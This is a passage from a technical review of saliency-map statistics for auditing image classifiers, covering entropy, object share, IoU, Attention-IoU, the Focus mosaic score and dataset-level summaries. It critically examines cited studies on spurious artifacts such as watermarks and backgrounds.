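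The other two heads had entropies of 2.91 and 2.97, so all three had between 17 and 20 effective patches. Muhumuza and Kalenzi remark that entropy alone did not single out the text-reading head. The largest weight on any one patch distinguished it more clearly, at 0.346 for that head and about 0.09 for the other two. This maximum is therefore worth recording alongside the entropy, although neither measure shows where the heavily weighted patches are.

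Muhumuza and Kalenzi then painted over the corner with realistic tissue texture. In images where the head had favoured the corner, its attention to the lungs was multiplied by 1.52 on average, compared with 0.99 in the others. This shows that the text attracted the head's attention. To test whether the head affected predictions, they switched it off in a classifier trained to recognise chest conditions. This changed 5% of the predictions, at about the same rate whether or not the head favoured the corner. Switching off all three heads changed 10%, again with no greater effect on images where the head favoured the corner.

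They conclude that the network also stores information about the text in other components. That is possible, but the results would be the same if the classifier made little use of the text. To tell these explanations apart, they would have had to measure how painting over the text changed the classifier's output. Low entropy did not establish that the classifier relied on the text, even though the text was a known artifact.

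### Training networks to have concentrated maps

The most direct evidence that concentration might matter for performance comes from work on detecting synthetic faces. *Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors* (Piland, Czajka and Sweet, 2023) builds on CYBORG, an earlier method that trains a detector to make its saliency maps resemble regions that people have marked. It uses class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, on a 7 by 7 grid. The maps' mean entropy was about 3.65 (38 effective cells) with ordinary training and 3.30 (27 cells) with CYBORG, while the human annotations had a mean of 3.0 (20 cells). CYBORG detectors also performed better on images from unfamiliar generators. Piland and colleagues asked whether lowering the entropy directly would help even more.

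They trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on 919 real faces from one collection and 902 synthetic faces from two generators. The test set had 100,000 real faces from two other collections and 100,000 synthetic faces from each of six generators. One of the six, StyleGAN2, had also produced some of the training images. For each training method, they trained the network ten times with different random seeds and kept the weights with the best validation accuracy.

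Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, a loss that penalises low probability for the correct class and is unrelated to the entropy of the map. The other methods add a term to this loss. The table gives the AUC for telling synthetic faces from real ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Term added to the classification loss | Mean AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 0.561 | 0.05 |
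| CYBORG | squared difference from the human map | 0.636 | 0.02 |
| HSEB | squared difference from the mean human entropy | 0.710 | 0.02 |
| FMMMSE | entropy | 0.758 | 0.03 |
| DROID | logarithm of the entropy | 0.731 | 0.05 |
| CYBORG + DROID | difference from the human map and logarithm of the entropy | 0.775 | 0.02 |

All three methods that control only entropy beat CYBORG, although none of them gives the network any information about where to look. When Piland and colleagues plotted all the runs together, AUC rose as entropy fell until it reached the best range, about 2.0 to 2.5, or 7 to 12 effective cells. Only FMMMSE, which minimises entropy, produced networks with entropies below 2.0, and those generally did worse. FMMMSE also produced the highest AUC of any single run, at an entropy of around 2.0.

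Piland and colleagues warn that forcing the entropy down makes a network overfit by pushing it toward spurious features, and they recommend DROID as the milder alternative. But FMMMSE had a higher mean AUC than DROID, 0.758 against 0.731. With ten runs each and standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05, that difference is only about one and a half standard errors, too small to establish that either method is better. The combined method's advantage over FMMMSE is equally uncertain. The gap between ordinary training and any of the entropy methods is far too large to be chance.

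The gradient of ln *H* is the gradient of *H* divided by *H*, so how DROID's pressure to concentrate compares with FMMMSE's depends on the entropy. For the same weight in the loss, DROID's pressure is about a quarter of FMMMSE's at an entropy of 3.65, equal at 1.0, and stronger below that. In practice, DROID's networks mostly ended with entropies between those of HSEB and FMMMSE, where its pressure is still weaker than FMMMSE's.

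The comparison cannot isolate the effect of entropy, because every method also changes the loss. An added loss term can alter what the network learns in ways unrelated to how concentrated its maps are, and pooling the runs mixes differences between methods with differences in entropy. Checking whether the runs with lower entropy did better within a single method would be more informative. Piland and colleagues also did not identify which features the detectors relied on. All the real training faces came from one collection, so a detector could have learned to recognise that collection's lighting or backgrounds. A higher AUC on other collections could mean that it relied less on these features, but the experiment gives no direct evidence of this.

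Schöttl had earlier trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to classify objects from the PASCAL VOC collection using a similar loss, which added 100 times the entropy of the Grad-CAM map to the usual loss. The average ellipsoidal area fell by 20% and the dispersion rose sixfold, but accuracy fell slightly on both the training and the test images. Each epoch, or pass through the training data, took 8 minutes 22 seconds instead of 4 minutes 35 seconds, because the entropy depends on gradients and training on it requires second derivatives. Schöttl tested on the same kind of images as in training, while Piland and colleagues tested mostly on images from new sources, which may be why only they found a benefit. Schöttl also used images cropped to the box around each object, which left too little background to show whether the added term moves saliency from the background to the object.

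On Schöttl's dog photograph, adding the entropy term to the loss widened the gap between the highest and lowest Grad-CAM values from 0.33 to 1.18 and focused the map more on the snout and eyes. The predicted probability stayed the same. An auditor who compares the entropies of two models' maps should therefore check whether either model was trained with such a term, since that alone would explain a more concentrated map.

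Other training methods can also increase concentration as a side effect. Adversarial training alters each training image in the way that most increases the loss, changing each pixel by at most a small amount ε. Chalasani and colleagues found that it raised the Gini index of integrated gradients by 0.06 on handwritten digits and by 0.081 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point in each case. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the index rose by 0.06 and accuracy fell by 4.7 points. They compared changes in the index because a digit image is mostly black, which by itself makes the maps sparse.

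Chalasani and colleagues' theory suggests that this kind of sparsity need not reduce reliance on an artifact. For single-layer networks, they show that adversarial training tends to shrink the weights of features whose association with the label is weaker than ε. They measure association as the average of the label, coded as 1 or −1, times the centred feature. Suppose a watermark pixel is white (1) in 95% of cat photographs and 5% of dog photographs, and black (0) otherwise. Its association is 0.45, which is above the ε of 0.3 they used for the digits. At that setting, the theorem would give no reason to expect the watermark's weight to shrink, but it would predict smaller weights for faint but legitimate cues.

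### Pruned networks and transformer attention

Pruning a network means removing some of its weights, usually those closest to zero. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned ResNet-18 in steps, retraining it after each one. Its accuracy on ImageNette, a ten-class set of photographs, was 84.15% before pruning and 83.99% after 70% of the weights were removed. The Gini index of its saliency maps rose at first, peaked at about 10% pruning for plain gradients and 20% for integrated gradients, and then levelled off.

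Suwal and colleagues also used CRAFT, which finds recurring visual patterns in a network's activations and estimates their importance, to see what the network had learned about parachutes. Before pruning, the most important pattern was brightly coloured canopies against the sky. From 30% pruning onward, they saw canopies mixed with water scenes and unrelated textures, and more use of the background. At 70%, most patterns other than the top one were mixed or irrelevant. They judged the patterns by eye and described only this class. Still, neither the accuracy nor the Gini index revealed the change. The background apparently became more important while the saliency maps stayed at least roughly as concentrated as before.

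Entropy was also a poor guide to how much of an image a transformer needs. Dallain and colleagues studied DINO, a transformer trained on unlabeled images. They revealed each ImageNet photograph in up to ten steps, starting with the region around the highest value in DINO's attention map. At each step, a classifier using DINO's features predicted what the object was. They expected photographs with low-entropy maps to need fewer steps, because a few regions would cover the object.

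The relationship went in that direction but was slight. Every photograph that remained misclassified throughout had a map with an entropy of at least 6.0, or 64 effective patches. But some photographs with low-entropy maps needed many steps even when one region already contained the whole object, and some with high-entropy maps needed only a few. Dallain and colleagues suggest that the classifier may sometimes need the surroundings to distinguish similar classes, or that cropping itself may interfere with the classification. They conclude that entropy does not reliably predict how many patches the classifier needs. Because their procedure resembles a measurement of effective complexity, this finding is also a reason not to substitute entropy for that measure.

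### What low and high entropy imply about an artifact

A map with low entropy must have at least one cell with a large share of the saliency. The largest share is never smaller than 1/*N*<sub>eff</sub>, so in a map with an entropy of 1.39, at least one cell has a quarter of the saliency or more. An auditor can check what that cell covers. It may be a watermark, but a small or distant object, or a reliable classifier that recognises dogs by their noses, would produce the same entropy.

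High entropy limits how much of the saliency a small artifact can have. Suppose that an artifact covers *m* of the 49 cells and has a share *s* of the saliency. The entropy is highest when the saliency is even within the artifact and even outside it, which gives

$$H \le -s\ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s) + s\ln m + (1-s)\ln(49-m)$$

In the face experiment, ordinary training produced an average entropy of 3.65. At that entropy, an artifact that fills one cell can have at most 18% of the saliency, and one that fills four cells can have at most 33%. At an entropy of 2.0, the limits are 65% and 89%. High entropy is therefore some evidence that a small artifact does not dominate the map. It is weaker evidence that the classifier does not rely on the artifact, because 18% is still almost nine times an even share for one cell, and the map may understate how much the artifact affects the output.

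A large artifact can cause high entropy. A network that identifies waterbirds by the water around them, or one that uses a colour tint from a particular camera, could have saliency over most of the image. High entropy can also come from a large object, a constant offset in the map or noise in the saliency method.

Reliance on an artifact can therefore raise or lower the entropy. If a bird fills nine cells and all the saliency is spread evenly over it, the entropy is ln 9 = 2.20. If half the saliency moves to a watermark in one cell, the entropy falls to 1.79. If half instead spreads evenly over water in the other 40 cells, the entropy rises to 3.64. An auditor who finds that one classifier has a lower entropy than another cannot tell from this which depends more on an artifact, unless they know roughly how large the artifact and the object are.

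## Measuring how much of a map lies on the object

Measuring where saliency falls requires knowing which pixels show the object. An object mask marks these pixels in a grid, with 1 for each object pixel and 0 for every other pixel. Many datasets have only bounding boxes, rectangles drawn around the objects, and auditors often use these as rough masks.

### Share, area and ratio

The simplest location statistic is the object share. If *A*<sub>i</sub> is the saliency of pixel *i* and *M*<sub>i</sub> is its mask value, then

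$$s = \frac{\sum_i A_i M_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

A large object gets a large share, *s*, of the saliency even when the map is uniform. Dividing by *a*, the fraction of the image that the object covers, corrects for this. The area-corrected share, *s*/*a*, is 1 for a uniform map. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer et al., 2019) uses both *s* and *s*/*a*, and counts only positive saliency.

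One can also divide the mean saliency per pixel inside the mask by the mean outside it:

$$r = \frac{s/a}{(1-s)/(1-a)}$$

Suppose an object covers 20% of an image and has 50% of the saliency. Its area-corrected share is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so an average pixel of the object has 2.5 times the saliency of an average pixel in the whole image. The background has the other 50% of the saliency spread over 80% of the image, which gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The inside-to-outside ratio is 2.5/0.625 = 4, so an average pixel of the object has 4 times the saliency of an average background pixel.

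The statistics can rank the same images differently, as the next table shows.

| Area of the object | Object share | Area-corrected share | Inside-to-outside ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 | 4.75 |
| 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 6.0 |

The largest object ranks first by object share and by ratio, but last by area-corrected share. The area-corrected share can never exceed 1/*a*, which is 1.67 for an object that covers 60% of the image, so it is best compared between objects of similar size. The ratio grows without limit as the saliency outside the mask approaches zero, and it is undefined when a box fills the whole image. Kohlbrenner and colleagues preferred the two shares because they avoid these numerical problems.

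*Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) was an early paper to use the ratio. It divides the mean outside the box by the mean inside it, so the example above would score 0.25 instead of 4, and high values indicate reliance on context. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the model and splits it at each layer among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. On the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, the paper compares a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises the statistics of many small image patches.

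On boats, the deep network and the Fisher vector classifier had fairly similar average precision (77.2 and 70.9 out of 100). But the outside-to-inside ratio was 0.28 for the deep network and 1.08 for the Fisher vector classifier, whose maps mostly marked the water below the boat. Lapuschkin and colleagues expected the Fisher vector classifier to do much worse on boats out of the water.

The ratio was less informative about horses. The Fisher vector classifier recognised many of them by a copyright tag in the bottom left corner, yet its ratio for horses was only 0.40, and seven other classes had higher values. *Automated Method for Evaluating Neural Network's Attention Focus* (Szandała and Maciejewski, 2021) reports that the tag is small and appears in only about a fifth of the horse photographs. A class average can easily hide such an artifact, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found this one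 by looking at the maps.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues used object shares to compare saliency methods. A high share is evidence for a saliency method only if the model uses the object, so they checked this first. They covered either the object's box or everything outside it with the dataset's mean colour, and the logit fell further when they covered the object, especially if it was small. An auditor instead trusts the saliency method and uses the share to judge the model.

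### Thresholds and single points

Object share depends on the total saliency on each side of the mask, so it doesn't distinguish faint saliency spread across the whole background from one intense spot there. Intersection over union (IoU) can distinguish them. To compute it, one first thresholds the map, for instance by keeping every cell with at least half of the maximum value. The IoU is the number of kept cells on the object divided by the number of cells that are kept, on the object, or both.

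*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, which uses only the point with the highest saliency. An image counts as a hit if this point lies on the object, and a dataset's score is the proportion of hits.

In the following made-up example, the object covers 20 of the map's 100 cells. Half of the saliency is spread evenly over those 20 cells, and only the distribution of the other half varies.

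| Saliency off the object | Object share | Ratio | IoU | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over the other 80 cells | 50% | 4 | 1.00 | hit |
| Even over 25 cells | 50% | 4 | 0.44 | hit |
| All in one cell | 50% | 4 | 0.00 | miss |

IoU and the pointing game both detect the single intense cell, which could be a watermark. But the map in the second row scores a hit in the pointing game, because each of its 25 background cells is slightly less salient than a cell on the object. IoU depends heavily on the threshold. Keeping every cell with at least a fifth of the maximum saliency includes the whole map in the first row and reduces its IoU from 1.00 to 0.20.

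A map can also score a miss when it describes the model correctly. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict the tags of web images, and in one photograph its map for "father" mostly highlighted the child. They took this as a sign that the network associates the word with the presence of a child. The map would score a miss if it were compared with a mask of the man.

### Boxes and coarse maps

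All these statistics depend on how well the mask fits the object. The earlier example of an object with 20% of the area and 50% of the saliency can illustrate this, if the saliency is spread evenly within the object and evenly outside it.

| Region treated as the object | Area | Share | Area-corrected share | Inside-to-outside ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mask | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Loose box that contains the object | 35% | 59% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
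| Tight box around half of the object | 10% | 25% | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The loose box raises the object share because it also includes saliency from the background, but it lowers the area-corrected share and the ratio. A box that is too tight lowers the object share, but it can still raise the other two figures if it contains the most salient part of the object. For example, if the half of the object inside the tight box is a dog's face with 40% of the total saliency, the area-corrected share is 4.0 and the ratio is 6.0.

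Even a box that touches the object on all four sides can be loose. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane photographed during take-off, whose slanted body leaves much of its box filled with sky. They also found higher context scores on ImageNet than on PASCAL VOC, and traced this to ImageNet boxes that often cover much less of the object. Loose boxes are a particular problem when the artifact is next to the object. If the box around a boat includes a strip of water, saliency on that water is counted as saliency on the boat.

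Coarse maps add further errors. Suppose a network relies only on a bird 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and its Grad-CAM map has 7 by 7 cells, each the size of the bird. If the bird fits exactly into one cell and the map marks only that cell, the object share is 100%. If the bird is 16 pixels further right and further down, it covers a quarter of each of four cells. The map might then mark all four equally, and the object share would be 25%, although the network relies on the bird just as much. The area-corrected share falls from 49 to 12.25, which still clearly favours the bird. A cell can also respond to things outside its block, since deeper layers take in larger areas of the image. When the map is coarse, a low object share for a small object is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the background.

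Szandała and Maciejewski used an object detector, Detectron2, to avoid drawing masks by hand. They computed the share of the Grad-CAM map inside each detected box and kept the highest share when there were several boxes. On a ResNet50 retrained to recognise nine broad classes, the average share was 85% for dogs and 74% for camels but only 28% for snowboards. The network still classified 82% of the snowboard images correctly, and the maps suggested that it was using the sky. Its accuracy on camels was only 23%, so a high share did not mean high accuracy. They did not correct for area, so the low share for snowboards may partly reflect the snowboards' size.

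They then applied the method to all 1,000 ImageNet classes with another network, VGG-11. The black-and-gold garden spider had an average share of 11%, and the maps highlighted its web. When they pasted a deer's head onto a web, the network classified the result as this spider, although it had classified both source pictures correctly. This is only one image, but it supports what the maps suggested, that the network relies on the web to identify the spider.

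Many of the other low scores were false alarms. "Seashore" had a share of 2.5% because the class has no object to put a box around, and "bell cote" had 1.5% because the detector had never learned to find one. Even so, the shares reduced the number of classes to inspect by hand.

The same calculation works with a box around a suspected artifact. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise smiles in celebrity portraits where smiling was correlated with wearing a necktie. They measured the share of saliency in a rectangle over the necktie before and after applying several methods for making the classifier fairer. Most methods that retrained the network or edited its internal representations moved saliency out of the rectangle. Changing the threshold at which a score counts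 as a smile left the maps unchanged, because the scores did not change. A classifier's decisions can therefore become fairer without any change in its saliency statistics.

### When the background changes

Adhikari and Mopuri (2024), in *Lost in Context*, computed object shares on images with altered backgrounds. They call the remaining saliency, 1 − *s*, the context share. They used two datasets. ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes and several versions of each photograph, which show the same object on different backgrounds. They built the other, ImageNet-CS, by degrading the original background with fog, snow, motion blur, noise or pixelation. From both datasets, they used only images where the background covers more than 30% of the area.

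The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet-9 of two ResNet50 networks, one trained on the full ImageNet and the other trained only on ImageNet-9.

| Background | Standard ResNet50 | ResNet50 trained on ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| From another image of the same class | 89.6% | 90.7% |
| Black | 88.1% | 84.5% |
| From a random class | 83.8% | 76.2% |
| From the next class in the list | 82.1% | 72.2% |

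Replacing the background lowered accuracy by an average of 10.0 points for the standard network and 14.9 for the other. Degrading the background lowered accuracy by 2.5 and 5.4 points, respectively.

Cutting out an object and pasting it onto a new background may disturb a network regardless of what the background shows. Comparing same-class with random-class backgrounds largely removes this problem because both involve pasting. The difference is 5.8 points for the standard network and 14.5 for the one trained on ImageNet-9, so the second relied considerably more on what the background showed. Its average context share was also higher, at over 60% compared with under 40%. The saliency maps came from Score-CAM, which weights each feature map by the class score the network gives when that map masks the image. The statistic ranked these two networks correctly, but this is only one comparison.

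The black backgrounds make the context shares harder to interpret. Adhikari and Mopuri expected almost no saliency on black pixels, but the context share exceeded 30%. It stayed about as high when they filled the background with noise or a mean colour, for both convolutional networks and transformers. They conclude that saliency methods assign importance to regions without information.

Saliency may also fall on the background because a coarse map spills over the object's edges, or because the network uses the object's outline, which a black background makes unusually clear. Adhikari and Mopuri also used only images in which the background covered more than 30% of the area, so an even map would have put more than 30% of its saliency there. Whatever the cause, a context share of 30% or 40% is not evidence that a network uses the scenery. The figure of over 60% for the network trained on ImageNet-9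 has a similar weakness, because they report it for all the conditions they tested, including one with black backgrounds.

They also compared objects that cover 30 to 50% of the image with objects that cover less than 20%. The context shares were similar, and they concluded that object size has little effect on how much a network uses context. But they did not correct for area. If the object share were 60% in both groups, the area-corrected share would be 1.5 for an object that covers 40% of the image and 4.0 for one that covers 15%. Saliency spread evenly over the image would give context shares of 60% and 85% for these two objects. Similar context shares therefore mean that the saliency was much denser on the small objects, and they don't show that size has little effect.

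The context share was about 20% higher in misclassified images than in correctly classified ones on ImageNet-9, and about 10% higher on ImageNet-CS. Errors caused by backgrounds could explain this difference. However, each map explains the class the network predicted, and some of the evidence for a wrong class may well lie away from the object. Computing maps for the true class as well would help separate these explanations.

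### Comparing two maps with Attention-IoU

Ordinary IoU and the pointing game need a binary mask, so they cannot compare one saliency map with another. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, developed a version that works with continuous values. One scales both grids to sum to one, which gives *P* and *Q*, and computes

$$B(P,Q) = \frac{\sum_i P_i Q_i}{\sum_i \left(\frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}\right)^2}$$

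The result is 1 if the grids are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. The mask score applies this formula to a saliency map and a mask. The heatmap score applies it to the saliency maps for two different labels on the same image, and needs no mask. Both scores are averages over a test set.

The three 100-cell maps in the earlier table have mask scores of 0.86, 0.82 and 0.28, which shows that a single intense cell off the object can sharply lower the score. An intense cell on the object can lower it just as sharply. If all the saliency lies in one of the object's 20 cells, the object share is 100% but the mask score is only 0.17. A sound classifier that recognises dogs by their noses could score lower than one with half of its saliency on a watermark.

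Serianni and colleagues tested the mask score on Waterbirds by varying how often the bird matched its background in training, with 20 networks trained at each level. As the proportion of matching images rose from 50% to 100%, the mean worst-group accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.21, and the mask score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42. These are drops of 74% and 42%, although the paper describes them as almost exactly proportional. The decline in the mask score was a useful sign of growing reliance on the background, but its size understated the loss of accuracy.

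They then studied CelebA, in which each portrait has 40 yes-or-no labels, including hair colour, hair shape and "Male". They trained networks to predict these labels and compared the map for each label with the map for "Male". Blond hair and wavy hair concern the same part of the image, and the predictions for both were about equally correlated with those for "Male" (0.34 and 0.37). Yet the heatmap score was higher for blond hair (0.72) than for wavy hair (0.65). The mask scores showed that the maps differed mainly around the eyes and nose, where the blond-hair maps had more saliency.

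They retrained the networks on subsets of the data with a stronger or weaker correlation between the training labels, to test whether that correlation caused the overlap. For wavy hair, the heatmap score fell as the correlation with "Male" weakened (a rank correlation of about 0.78), but for blond hair the score did not change significantly. Serianni and colleagues suggest that some unlabelled factor connects blond hair with "Male", in which case balancing the labels would not remove the bias.

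They did not identify such a factor, and the overlap could also have a harmless cause. For example, the network might use eyebrow colour, which is reasonable evidence of blond hair but lies close to the features it uses to predict gender. The heatmap score cannot distinguish two features in the same place.

Serianni and colleagues' results for eyeglasses illustrate this limitation. The heatmap score between "Eyeglasses" and "Male" was 0.86, although the predictions' correlation was only 0.26. They trained separate networks to predict "Male" from portraits with glasses and from portraits without them. With glasses, the saliency moved from the eyes to the mouth, presumably because the glasses hid the features around the eyes. They conclude that the networks used different features for the two labels, and that the score was high because those features are in the same place.

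Lipstick is a more convincing case of bias. Its map had the highest heatmap score of all the labels, 0.94, and spread over the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair instead of concentrating on the mouth, as one would expect. The predictions for lipstick and "Male" also had a correlation of 0.88. Yet worst-group accuracy for lipstick was moderately high. Serianni and colleagues found no strong relationship between mask score and worst-group accuracy across the 17 labels with a matching mask, so the close agreement on Waterbirds did not carry over to real portraits.

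### Mosaics in place of masks

The Focus score requires only class labels. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, join four images into a 2 by 2 mosaic. Two of the images belong to a target class and two to other classes, all in random positions. They compute a saliency map of the whole mosaic for the target class, and then the fraction of the positive saliency *R* that lies on the two target images:

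$$F = \frac{R(\text{img}_1) + R(\text{img}_2)}{R(\text{mosaic})}$$

The target images make up half of the mosaic, so a map unrelated to the class should score about 0.5. On a network trained to distinguish cats from dogs, Grad-CAM had a mean Focus of 0.94. The mean fell to 0.49 with random weights, and to about 0.5 when only the last layer was randomised. Rao and colleagues use similar grids, but in their standard form each class appears only once.

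Focus scores differ greatly between saliency methods. Arias-Duart and colleagues tested three architectures on four datasets. Grad-CAM scored between 0.79 and 0.97, while integrated gradients scored between 0.50 and 0.69 on the same networks. An auditor therefore can't interpret a Focus of 0.6 without knowing the saliency method's usual range.

To look for biases, they made mosaics from two classes at a time, identified the pairs with the lowest mean Focus, and inspected the highest- and lowest-scoring mosaics for each pair. For one such pair, peacocks and common iguanas, the saliency for "peacock" lay mostly on the peacocks in a mosaic with a Focus of 0.82, but much of it lay on the iguanas' heads in one with a Focus of 0.49. Common iguanas have a round patch on the jowl that resembles the eye-like spots on a peacock's feathers, and this patch was hardly visible in the higher-scoring mosaic.

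In another pair, classrooms and kindergartens, the network had trouble finding evidence for "classroom" in images without tables, and the Focus fell from 0.85 to 0.60. These images lacked a feature that the network associates with classrooms, whereas the iguana images contained one that it associates with peacocks. People inferred both features by looking at the maps. Removing the iguana's patch or adding tables to a classroom would be a more direct test.

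*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) extends the Focus score to negative saliency, which should mark evidence against the target class. Positive saliency counts as true positives (TP) on the target images and as false positives (FP) on the others. Negative saliency counts as false negatives (FN) on the target images and as true negatives (TN) on the others. Focus is then precision, TP/(TP + FP), and one can also compute sensitivity, TP/(TP + FN), and specificity, TN/(TN + FP).

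Suppose that the positive scores add up to 6 on the target images and 2 on the other images, while the negative scores add up to −1 and −3. Using the absolute values of these sums, the precision is 6/8 = 0.75, the sensitivity is 6/7 = 0.86 and the specificity is 3/5 = 0.60. The specificity is the share of the total absolute score on the other images that is negative, as it should be, so the map is less reliable on those images than the Focus alone would suggest.

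The additional scores can reveal differences that Focus misses, but they depend on how often a method produces negative values. Maps from B-cos networks, whose modified architecture makes them easier to explain, had high precision but near-zero specificity because they contained hardly any negative saliency. On ImageNet mosaics, no method reached a mean specificity of 0.6 with ResNet50. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map with a single salient pixel gets a perfect score if that pixel is on a target image. They recommend considering the scores together with the model's accuracy, since either a weak model or a weak saliency method can produce a poor score.

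A low score may partly reflect how the network handles mosaics. A common objection to these scores is that mosaics are unlike the images the network was trained on. Arias-Duart and colleagues chose mosaics to avoid the unnatural look of images with noise or blacked-out regions, and they argue that only the seams are unfamiliar. But their networks were trained on single images 224 pixels wide, while the mosaics are 448 pixels wide and contain several objects, often from three classes. For AlexNet and VGG16 to process the larger size, an extra step averages neighbouring cells of the feature maps, which may give the later layers unusual inputs. Focus also tended to be higher when the two target images were next to each other.

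A more serious limitation for an audit is that Focus counts saliency on an image's background as correct, because each image in the mosaic keeps its own background. Fresz and colleagues note that if all the images of a class share a background that no other class has, the scores will be high even though the model is biased. A network that recognises cats only by a watermark could get a perfect Focus if both cat images have the watermark and the other two images do not. Focus can detect evidence that appears in the wrong class, as with the iguanas, but it cannot replace a mask for finding artifacts that consistently accompany the right class.

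## Summarising a dataset and setting a baseline

Once an auditor has an object share or an entropy for every test image, they have to turn those numbers into a claim about the model. The mean is the obvious summary, but it can hide reliance on an artifact. Suppose that a classifier's object share is 0.70 on ordinary images and 0.30 on the 5% of images that carry a watermark. The mean is then

$$0.95\times 0.70 + 0.05\times 0.30 = 0.68$$

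and an auditor who doesn't know that it would otherwise have been 0.70 has no reason to be suspicious.

The lower tail is more informative. If the shares are normally distributed around these two averages with a standard deviation of 0.15, the watermark lowers the median of a 1,000-image test set only from 0.70 to 0.69. But it raises the number of images with a share below 0.40 from about 23 to about 59, and 37 of those 59 have the watermark. A summary should therefore include a low percentile, or a count of images below a fixed threshold, as well as the mean.

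Checking the lower tail finds only rare artifacts. If 95% of the cat photographs carry the watermark, a low share is normal for cats, and the few photographs without the watermark end up in the upper tail. Comparing class means would work better in this case, because the mean would be much lower for cats than for dogs.

### Classes, groups and errors

Pooling classes can also mislead an auditor comparing two image collections, because the mix of classes may differ. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays from one US hospital. They tested it there, at a second US hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi, and computed the area-corrected share for a region covering the lungs and heart.

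The median share across all the findings that the network flagged was almost the same at the two US hospitals (difference −0.010, 95% interval −0.042 to 0.028). But of the six findings with enough cases to compare, five had a significantly lower share at the second hospital, including enlarged hearts (lower by 0.23) and collapsed lungs (lower by 0.19), and none had a significantly higher one. These drops didn't show in the overall median because the second hospital had a different mix of findings.

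Chapagai and colleagues also compared correct flags with wrong ones. At the first hospital, a correct flag had a higher share than a wrong one 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. In Hanoi the figure was 62%, but when calculated separately for each finding, it was typically 53%. Much of the difference between the hospitals therefore came from which findings the network flagged and how often its flags for each finding were wrong.

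The pattern was different for negative predictions. When the network missed a finding, its map was usually more concentrated on the chest than when it correctly predicted no finding, presumably because the X-ray contained real evidence, but not quite enough to reach the threshold. Comparing all correct predictions with all wrong ones would mix the two patterns.

The more groups an auditor compares, the more differences will appear by chance. Chapagai and colleagues used the Holm correction, which raises the p-values enough to keep the probability of any false positives at most 5%.

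### Sorting images to find the ones worth looking at

Per-image scores also tell an auditor where to look. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, turn each saliency map into a set of salient pixels *S* and compare it with the object's pixels *G*. Besides the IoU, they compute the fraction of the salient pixels that lie on the object and the fraction of the object that is salient:

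$$SC = \frac{|S\cap G|}{|S|}, \qquad GTC = \frac{|S\cap G|}{|G|}$$

Combining these scores with whether the prediction was correct gives eight cases.

| Overlap of the map and the object | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High SC, low GTC (part of the object) | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| High GTC, low SC (object and surroundings) | Context dependent | Context confusion |
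| Low IoU (mostly surroundings) | Sufficient context | Distractor |

The "sufficient context" images are especially useful for finding artifacts because their predictions are correct, so a list of errors would omit them. Boggust and colleagues showed a dermatologist the results for a melanoma classifier with 82% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. Filtering for this case turned up images correctly classified as benign whose saliency maps highlighted artifacts found only in that dataset's benign images. After seeing how many images had saliency away from the lesion, the dermatologist wanted to discard the model.

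The dermatologist was more interested than worried when the maps covered both the lesion and the skin around it, because cancer cells can extend beyond the visible edge. The session lasted 30 minutes and involved one person, and nobody removed the artifacts to see whether the predictions changed. Still, the session shows that sorting can quickly lead an expert to a plausible problem.

Rao and colleagues sorted maps by location score, divided them into percentile ranges and averaged the maps within each range. They found that saliency methods behaved consistently on most images but deviated considerably on those with the best and worst scores. Averaging worked because their test images had each class in a fixed quarter of a grid. With ordinary photographs, averaging would blur together objects in different places, though a stamp that is always in the same corner would remain visible.

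### Uncertainty over images and over training runs

An auditor can use the bootstrap to estimate how precisely a test set measures a mean score. The auditor draws as many images as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, recomputes the mean, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of these means form a confidence interval. If the test set has several images of each patient, the auditor should draw patients instead of images, because images of the same person resemble one another.

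This interval describes one trained network, which is enough to decide whether to deploy it. It isn't enough to show that one training method leads to less reliance on the background than another, because training again with a new random seed changes the initial weights and the order of the images, and produces a different network.

In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) trained transformers to recognise bird species. They pretrained some on captions and others on class labels, then trained all of them on the labels. With one saliency method, the background's share of the saliency averaged 61.4% in those pretrained on captions and 68.5% in those pretrained on labels. They compared the two on every test image for each of three seeds, which gave 8,646 pairs and a p-value below 10<sup>−308</sup>.

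That p-value assumes the 8,646 pairs are independent, but there were only three networks per training method. If the method made no difference, the results would still point in the same direction for all three seeds a quarter of the time. The better evidence is that the result had the same direction with a second saliency method and on photographs of pets.

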